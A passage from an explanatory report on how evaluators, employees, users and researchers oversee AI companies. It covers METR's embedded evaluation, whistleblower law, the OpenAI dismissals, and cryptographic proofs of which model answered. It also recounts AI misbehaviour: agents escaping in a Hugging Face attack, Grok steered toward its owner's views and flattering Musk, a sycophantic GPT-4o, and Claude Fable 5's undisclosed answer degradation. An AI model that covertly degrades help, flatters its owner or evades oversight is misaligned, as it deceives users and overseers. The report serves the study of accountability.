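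This is a reasonable concern, since a technique that speeds up research at Anthropic might do the same elsewhere. But the same concern could justify removing almost any important fact about acceleration, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. The company also had commercial reasons for secrecy while preparing to sell shares to the public. Still, there is no clear sign that Anthropic was suppressing bad news. METR was free to publish the conclusion that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

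The October terms would not allow such broad redactions, because the categories are narrow and Anthropic defined them in advance. But the terms might still leave readers of a similar study with little evidence. Any account of why Anthropic's research has accelerated would probably need details of its training methods and computing power, which Anthropic regards as trade secrets. A second evaluator with access to the same private evidence could partly remedy this, much like the backchecks that exposed false reports in Gujarat. It could say whether METR's conclusions followed from that evidence without publishing the secrets.

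### Money and independence

On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and an evaluator should not accept payment that depends on its findings.

By this standard Accenture doesn't qualify, because it does a lot of other business with Anthropic. That business also fits badly with Anthropic's own requirement, as Clubic describes it, that evaluators not depend on the company financially. Goodfire is a more difficult case because the evidence is mixed. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz thinks its project looks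 much like contract work for OpenAI.

METR says that donations fund it, and in *Featured Research* it adds that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks. It does accept free use of the companies' models. In August 2026, METR announced in *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is unlikely to need the companies' money soon. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

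The need for access may put more pressure on evaluators than money does. METR can't do its most valuable work unless a company gives it access, and a company might prefer to invite someone less critical. Anthropic hasn't obviously done this so far. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic then gave METR much greater access. This shows that METR could publish serious criticism without losing access, though one example doesn't show that a company would tolerate a finding that threatened an important release.

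METR also has some leverage of its own, because there are few qualified evaluators. Barnes says METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. If METR withdrew and explained why, Anthropic could not easily find an equally credible replacement. This leverage would weaken if companies could present a paid consultant's report to the public as an adequate substitute.

### Standards and audit laws

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched an organisation called AVERI in January 2026 to promote audits of AI companies. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, argued that a credible audit requires deep and secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The paper defined four assurance levels, from the lowest, a time-limited audit of an AI system, to the highest, continuous checking that should work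 even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

Apollo's four months at OpenAI and the six-day Hugging Face investigation are near the bottom of this scale. METR's team at Anthropic probably ranks higher because its access is broader and more continuous. The team still relies on Anthropic for complete records and honest answers, and a company determined to hide something could presumably keep it out of the systems the team can see.

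Some laws will make outside checks compulsory. Starting in January 2028, Illinois's SB 315, enacted on 6 July 2026, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing their models, but doesn't require them to use any. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

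The Illinois law requires a company to have an audit but lets it hire the auditor, as Gujarat's original scheme did. A developer could comply by hiring a firm that already does other business with it, unless the state's rules or the firm's reputation prevent this. Published summaries could also leave out as much evidence as METR's report did.

### Who can act on a bad finding

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish a finding, object to a redaction or leave, but it cannot stop a training run or a release.

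The company itself can act, as OpenAI did when it patched its monitoring system after outside researchers found a problem. This was an easy concession, because OpenAI benefits from working monitors and the patches didn't require it to delay a model. Slowing down research is a much bigger concession.

Anthropic's reaction to the acceleration report was more cautious. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but his statement of 5 November didn't announce any change to the company's training or release plans. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security. The analysis would cover where the company stood under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more capable models. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has already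 been crossed. But Anthropic applies the policy itself, and McCandlish is the officer responsible for it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Amodei called for the industry to slow down before METR had finished the report, so the report can't have caused his call.

At OpenAI, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and a critical report from Apollo or METR would make it harder for the committee to do nothing. State officials have stronger powers, though they may see only the published version of the report. California's attorney general could cite an evaluator's findings in his lawsuit, but he would probably have to fight OpenAI for any evidence it had redacted.

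Congress could also demand the hidden evidence. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack in September. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full acceleration report, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Legislators would not need a new investigation, since METR has already written the 100 pages and Anthropic has a copy.

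## Employees who speak across company lines

Employees are well placed to warn others about a risky decision, but their company can fire them and has a legal claim to much of what they know. In 2024 a few employees of the leading AI companies demanded the right to warn the public about risks. In 2026 more than a thousand signed a joint statement, but that autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers and left their colleagues unsure which contacts with outsiders were safe.

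### Silence in exchange for equity

Most companies make employees promise to keep trade secrets. A non-disparagement agreement goes further by forbidding criticism, even if it is true and reveals nothing confidential. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and to promise not to reveal that it existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned.

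OpenAI let departing employees keep their equity only if they agreed to stay quiet, much as merchant guilds had used their members' privileges at home to keep them away from a city. For some employees, the equity was most of what they owned. Kokotajlo, who chose to give up his rather than agree, said it made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Altman responded that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to equity. OpenAI said it had never taken vested equity from anyone. Piper then reported on company documents that gave OpenAI this power and carried Altman's signature. Before the end of May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

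On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that cover criticism about risks, and to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected. They also asked for a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and for companies not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after those channels fail. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

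All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Their caution is understandable, but anonymous signatures do little to solve a coordination problem, because an employee deciding whether to speak can't tell which colleagues would join her.

### More than a thousand names

On 28 July 2026 a much larger group published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace development across the whole frontier.

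The employees' statement asked for the ability to slow development if necessary, not for a slowdown yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes this more accurately than *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), which presented the statement as a call to slow development. The modest wording allowed people who disagreed to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was locked in a deadly race, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

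The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Jasmine Wang of OpenAI later put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier companies. The statement's website listed prominent signatories by name and employer, so a colleague could have spotted an impostor. These signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Google and Meta. Encode, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, helped to organise the statement.

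OpenAI and Anthropic both quickly endorsed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. Their support made signing safer, but it also makes the signatures weaker evidence that the signatories were acting independently. No signatory threatened to stop work, and the endorsements did not bind either company. The statement may have been most useful for creating what John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, called common knowledge. Employees who privately worried about the pace of research could now see that many others did too, and that those others knew this about one another.

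The statement's effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed the week before. On the day of the statement, Altman said in a podcast that companies might have to pace development, citing the escaped agents. OpenAI employees had helped outsiders expose the company's failure, and METR's August report on the attack contributed to a resignation at Anthropic, a competitor. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned days after the report reached him, with a widely read warning that some of his peers thought AI had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Amodei and Altman publicly supported pacing soon afterwards.

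Congress has moved more slowly. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of the most capable systems, by December 2026. Her version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Outsiders would learn more about automated research, but the bill would not by itself create the international tools the signatories wanted.

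### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that AI developers should preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Its other authors included Wang and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak later became OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang coined the term "pacing", according to the three researchers' account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

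The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026 some employees of AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. This was a coordination problem, since a developer that kept its models' reasoning readable might lose ground to one that didn't. Balesni said that he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets from the version he shared.

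On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, gives the date as 1 October.

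The two men say the company gave them different explanations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that it suspected him of leaking. Both say the company also cited the disappearing messages.

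Wang said her dismissal concerned an executive's email inbox. She wrote that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT team did nothing when she asked it to remove access she no longer needed. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately, according to her account in Financial Express.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and support open dialogue with other safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak or to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier.

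OpenAI replied the next day that the three dismissed employees had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

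OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the three broke its rules. It hasn't shown that any of them was the source of the Astra story. All three deny it, and so does Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired. The researchers, for their part, haven't proved that OpenAI dismissed them because of their views. They had criticised the company openly while working there, and Korbak had written that he was very happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. OpenAI may also have good legal reasons for not describing misconduct by people the public can identify.

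But parts of the company's explanation are hard to reconcile with what Wang and the letter said. A spokeswoman said OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself, but that access was the only reason Wang reported receiving. The company called its policies clear, while the letter said staff were developing internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's earlier dismissals did not help its case either. When it dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, it also dismissed another safety researcher, Pavel Izmailov, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

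OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The company's November agreement with METR, though narrow, counts against Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back.

### How losing one person can silence others

Dismissing one employee can affect many others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will.

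Suppose ten employees will each speak out once a certain number of the others have, and their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, and the two of them prompt the person with threshold 2. This continues until all ten have spoken. If the person with threshold 1 leaves the company, the first employee still speaks, but the next most willing person needs two others to speak first and only one has. The remaining eight stay silent, although they are no less concerned than before.

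In this group, the number of people who speak equals the threshold of the person who leaves. If the person with threshold 9 leaves, the other nine all speak. If the person with threshold 5 leaves, five people speak and four wait. If the boldest employee, with threshold 0, leaves, no one speaks.

This result is the same whether the missing employee leaked secrets, took a better job or lost her job for criticising the company. But a dismissal can also raise the thresholds of those who remain. If all ten stayed but each needed one more person to go first than before, nobody would speak. A vague explanation for the dismissal probably raises thresholds further, since employees who know exactly which rule a colleague broke can avoid breaking it themselves.

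Real groups may be less fragile. If the original group had included a second person with threshold 1, everyone else would still have spoken after the loss of one of the two. A dismissal can also anger people enough to lower their thresholds, and Wang urged OpenAI's employees to take a stand. The evidence that the dismissals have silenced people comes mostly from the three researchers, who say former colleagues told them they were afraid. Mowshowitz noted in his account of the firings that nobody then working at OpenAI had commented.

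That silence is hard to interpret. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for what people do when they misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. When many people do this, each underestimates how many others agree with her. Kuran applied the idea to the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which seemed secure until they collapsed within months in 1989. Executives who punish criticism can therefore mislead themselves about what their staff think. They can also mislead an evaluator who asks employees whether they have concerns.

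Pressure can also make agreement look stronger than it is, as it may have with the last signatures on the November 2023 staff letter. Some people may have signed *Pacing the Frontier* because their bosses had. The statement is good evidence that employees will speak publicly when their employers approve, but much weaker evidence of how many would do so against their employers' wishes.

### What the law protects

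Legal protection could make speaking first less risky. The main rules in California and the European Union protect employees who go to officials or, in some cases, the public. A proposed US federal law would offer similar protection.

| | California's SB 53 | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | A bill, still pending in November 2026 | In force, and extended to the EU's AI Act from August 2026 |
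| Who | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, among others |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI rules | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI | A breach of EU law in the areas covered, including the AI Act |
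| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, or colleagues with authority to act | The company's reporting channel, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |
| Does a private evaluator count? | No | No | Not normally, but a company can appoint an outside body to run its reporting channel |

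California's governor signed the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Developers must also send the reporting employee monthly updates and share summaries with officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

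But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and the law limits how that harm could come about. An engineer who has noticed that a new design makes a model harder to monitor may not be able to connect it to such a specific danger. An older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to officials or managers, but it wouldn't cover a report about a dangerous decision that is legal.

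The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover more people. It would entitle an employee who wins her case to reinstatement and double back pay, and she could not sign away her rights in a contract. The bill's lead sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

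The EU rules go furthest because they sometimes protect employees who speak publicly, for example if authorities have failed to act on their report in time or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. But telling an evaluator in confidence is not a public disclosure, and European protection would be of limited use to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

Under all these rules, Balesni would have had a better chance of protection for talking to OpenAI executives than for talking to Greenblatt. Korbak would likewise have been more likely to be protected for talking to executives than to METR, even though OpenAI had asked him to work with METR. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill includes the independent organisation that the *Right to Warn* signatories wanted as a channel. An employee who talks to a private evaluator therefore relies mainly on the company's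 permission.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit that permission. Engineers know valuable methods and can take them to a competitor. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of inducing a former xAI engineer to take trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI did so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). A company that often tolerated informal disclosures would also find it harder to claim in court that the information was secret.

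The security argument is stronger, because a thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. In September 2026 two senators introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and protect models from theft, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The Free Press Journal also mentions that a Saudi national was recently arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Given these risks, a company that found employees using disappearing messages with a suspected leaker would have good reason to investigate. Korbak called such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They reduce what a thief could find on a stolen phone, but they also delete evidence that could have shown whether Korbak had leaked anything.

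Spreading some methods is also dangerous. Pachocki called the report about Astra confused, but he worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a design makes models more capable and their reasoning harder to read, publishing the details could help competitors copy it. But secrecy makes it harder for companies to agree not to use such a design, because each would have to trust that the others weren't already using it.

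Employees can often warn about a danger without revealing a method. Balesni, for example, describes sharing a proposal without its secrets. Similarly, an engineer could tell METR that the next model will be harder to monitor without explaining how it works. But an evaluator would soon need those details to check her claim. Anthropic's rule against sharing model architectures with METR would usually exclude the most relevant ones, and an OpenAI engineer may not be among the employees Apollo can interview. An engineer could still go to California's attorney general, but only if she could show reasonable cause to believe the danger met the law's definition.

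## Users and outside researchers who made companies reverse course

Users and outside researchers usually don't work for the AI company they criticize, so it can't fire them, but they see only what it sends them. In 2025 and 2026 their public complaints led Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI to reverse decisions about their chatbots, sometimes within a day or so. The critics had no formal power over the companies, which remained free to make similar decisions again.

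### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 along with its *System Card* (2026), a 319-page document on the model's abilities and safety. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Simon Willison quoted a passage from the card that soon became notorious, in which Anthropic said it had limited the model's effectiveness for "requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on the infrastructure for training large language models. Fable could visibly hand requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, but a user who asked for help with frontier AI development would get a weaker answer without being told.

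Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by rewriting the prompt, using a steering vector to shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or retraining a small set of the model's weights. It expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to the original wording in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The reaction was hostile, even from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected many of the complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to a tool in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic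 was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others' attempts to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

Anthropic reversed course on 10 June, apologising for making "the wrong tradeoff" and saying that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it had hidden the limits because users can probe visible safeguards, which therefore take longer to make robust. Hidden safeguards had a real advantage, since they could target requests more narrowly and block fewer innocent users. Anthropic warned that users might now see more false alarms.

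The restriction itself remained. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it, while Mowshowitz argued that the company had legitimate reasons to keep competitors from building frontier models with Fable, as long as it did so openly. An Anthropic help page with figures from September 2026 still lists a classifier for frontier AI development. Users pay even for requests that the classifier blocks before Claude responds.

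Notifying users was a fairly easy concession, since the policy affected so little traffic. Anthropic also had reason to avoid a prolonged dispute, having confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. A complaint about data retention was harder to satisfy. Anthropic stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run its new safety classifiers, and Microsoft restricted Fable internally because of this, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. The retention rule was still in place when Anthropic gave way on the hidden limits.

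Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the hidden limits conflicted with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how the model should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should be open about any way it is failing to help. Anthropic had trained the model towards one standard and then changed its behaviour after training. A company could use the same methods to make a model less honest with members of one political party, or with a single person, and governments could pressure it to do so. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to make such changes without disclosing them, so that an employee who discovered one would have a clear violation to report.

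### Changed instructions for Grok

In February 2025, users got Grok 3, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to show its standing instructions. One told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for making the change without asking anyone, and xAI removed the instruction.

In May Grok began answering unrelated posts on Musk's social network, X, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. People could tell something was wrong without seeing Grok's instructions. xAI said that someone had changed the instructions without authorisation, and promised to review future changes, monitor Grok around the clock and publish the instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July, outsiders could see that xAI had published and then deleted a line encouraging politically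 incorrect claims.

The same month, Grok 4's displayed searches showed users that it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The published instructions didn't explain this, and when Willison repeated the test, he found no instruction that called for such a search. He guessed that Grok ran the search because it could identify Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later and instructed Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

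Later checks again found xAI steering Grok's answers. In September 2025 The New York Times published a test of Grok on 41 political questions under successive versions of its instructions. By July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. Musk had publicly promised to fix an answer that named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and the next day Grok named low fertility instead. In November Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulative prompts, which may explain some of the flattery, but outsiders could not rule out a change in training.

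### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu, so users could see the change for themselves. Many said they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and some described losing a friend. About a day later, Altman agreed to let paying subscribers keep GPT-4o, and he soon promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew it.

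The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restricted it to paying subscribers and made a newer model the default.

OpenAI had also limited the concession. In September 2025, users noticed that some of their conversations with GPT-4o suddenly sounded different. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that sent sensitive or emotional messages to another model. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons for this, but people who had chosen GPT-4o from the menu were not always getting it.

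### How much outsiders could detect, and what they won

Anthropic's change would have been the hardest of the three companies' changes for outsiders to detect from outputs alone. Most organisations would never have received an altered answer, and those that did could have mistaken it for an ordinary error. The research firm SemiAnalysis said it was already seeing filters on its work, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*, but this doesn't show that it could recognise a hidden one. The critics learned of the policy because Anthropic disclosed it, and punishing a company for such a disclosure could discourage others from making one.

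Statistical tests can help detect a swapped model, but they can also miss substitutions and raise false alarms. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites evidence that comparing a service's outputs with reference samples fails to reveal a substitute model that produces 20 per cent or less of the replies. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a provider's hidden instructions can change a model's text so much that an honest provider appears to have swapped the model.

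Leaving was easy for some users but didn't always get them what they wanted. A programmer could send her requests to another company's model. Someone attached to GPT-4o could cancel her subscription, but she would still lose the model because only OpenAI had the weights. People who read Grok's posts on X could be affected without choosing to use it. Some customers have also switched products over military contracts, but Anthropic and OpenAI reversed these decisions without waiting for customers to leave in large numbers, apparently because of bad publicity and the possibility of losing customers.

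xAI made the broadest concession, because publishing its instructions gave outsiders evidence for later checks, including the one by The New York Times. It still wrote the instructions and could change them at will. Anthropic gave up secrecy for one set of restrictions, and OpenAI postponed the removal of one model. None of the companies gave users a vote, a veto or a right to inspect what they were using.

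The GPT-4o episode also supports the objection that users may demand what they like rather than what is safe. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively flattering. Some expert testers had felt something was off, but OpenAI went ahead, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it. A model that agrees with everything may please people while encouraging a delusion or a dangerous plan. Several families have since sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o contributed to suicides.

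However, users also helped expose that problem by publicly mocking the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Users are often good at noticing that a product has changed, but much worse at judging risks to other people. Their demand to know about Fable's limits is therefore easier to defend than a demand for unlimited help with AI development. A company can tell users that it has restricted a model without letting them decide whether the restriction is necessary.

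### Permission to test

Researchers looking for hidden changes often have to act like the people a company wants to keep out. They send thousands of strange prompts, try to extract instructions and probe safeguards. The company's terms of service may forbid this, and it can close their accounts. In the United States, researchers also worry about liability under laws against hacking and against bypassing technical protections.

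Account bans are the more immediate threat. The artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce frames from films, and Midjourney banned him. A banned user can no longer repeat the experiment or check whether the company has fixed the problem. People who rely on the same account for other work may also censor themselves to avoid a ban.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers acted in good faith and followed rules for disclosing problems. The paper called the first promise a legal safe harbor and the second a technical one, for which independent reviewers could help decide who qualified. Hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter supporting the idea.

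Companies have only partly adopted the proposed protections for researchers. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the boundaries remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta also had protections for security research in 2024, but each kept the final say over who was acting in good faith, so even researchers who followed the rules depended on the judgement of the company they had embarrassed. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. It protects researchers only if the company whose system they test adopts it.

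A safe harbor would mainly help with problems that testing can reveal. It wouldn't require a company to share instructions or records. An organisation like METR can negotiate access to them, but an independent researcher with an ordinary account usually can't.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptography could give users evidence that doesn't depend on a company's word. In early November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It lets a provider prove that a particular model generated a particular reply without revealing the model's weights.

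The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights. After each reply, the provider produces a proof, which the user checks against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply. If another model wrote the reply, the check should fail. For a request of 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), the proof is about 19 megabytes and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The fingerprint takes 39 minutes to create and covers about 16 million requests.

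Proofs require much more computation from the provider. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, and needed about 70 to 95 times as much processor time as a standard system takes to read the same text. A company could reduce the computation by proving only one reply in a hundred, chosen after it had sent them all. But random checks across all customers could easily miss a change like Anthropic's, which would have affected about three requests in 10,000, so the organisations most likely to be targets would have to request proofs themselves.

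The prototype also doesn't fit how companies normally run their models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than many real conversations need, and works on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks its words predictably. Commercial services generally use a different arithmetic and choose words partly at random. Researchers compared 192 replies produced with ordinary arithmetic against the whole-number version, and none matched that version's top choice at every position, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An honest company could therefore fail an exact check. Anthropic has not announced plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services.

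Users would also need to get the fingerprint from someone they trust, since a dishonest provider could publish a cheaper model's fingerprint under a more famous model's name. An outside evaluator could supply it by recording the fingerprint of the model it tested. Customers could then check that they were getting the same model, which would make the evaluator's report more useful. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, companies have their own reason to want such proofs, which could expose an insider who had tampered with a model.

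A mature version of FlashProve could have shown that a message meant for GPT-4o had gone to another model, or that Anthropic had applied a steering vector or retrained some of Fable's weights. It would have helped little with Grok's instructions, because a user can't check a reply against the full input if the provider hides part of it. Song notes that existing systems of this kind, including FlashProve, do not account for hidden prompts or hidden reasoning. A proof also couldn't have revealed Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk if the tendency was already in the model, since the right model would have produced the answer and the check would have passed. For the same reason, the check would pass a model whose weights already contained a secret loyalty when the company made the fingerprint.

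Song, an independent researcher, proposes a system that would also commit the provider to its hidden instructions. A user could then tell that xAI had changed Grok's instructions, but not what the new ones were. Song's preprint reports a full test on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, where producing a proof took about 100 times as long as generating the reply. The system checks a sample of the computation, and at its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Stricter settings would catch smaller changes, but each proof would require more computation.

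## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense

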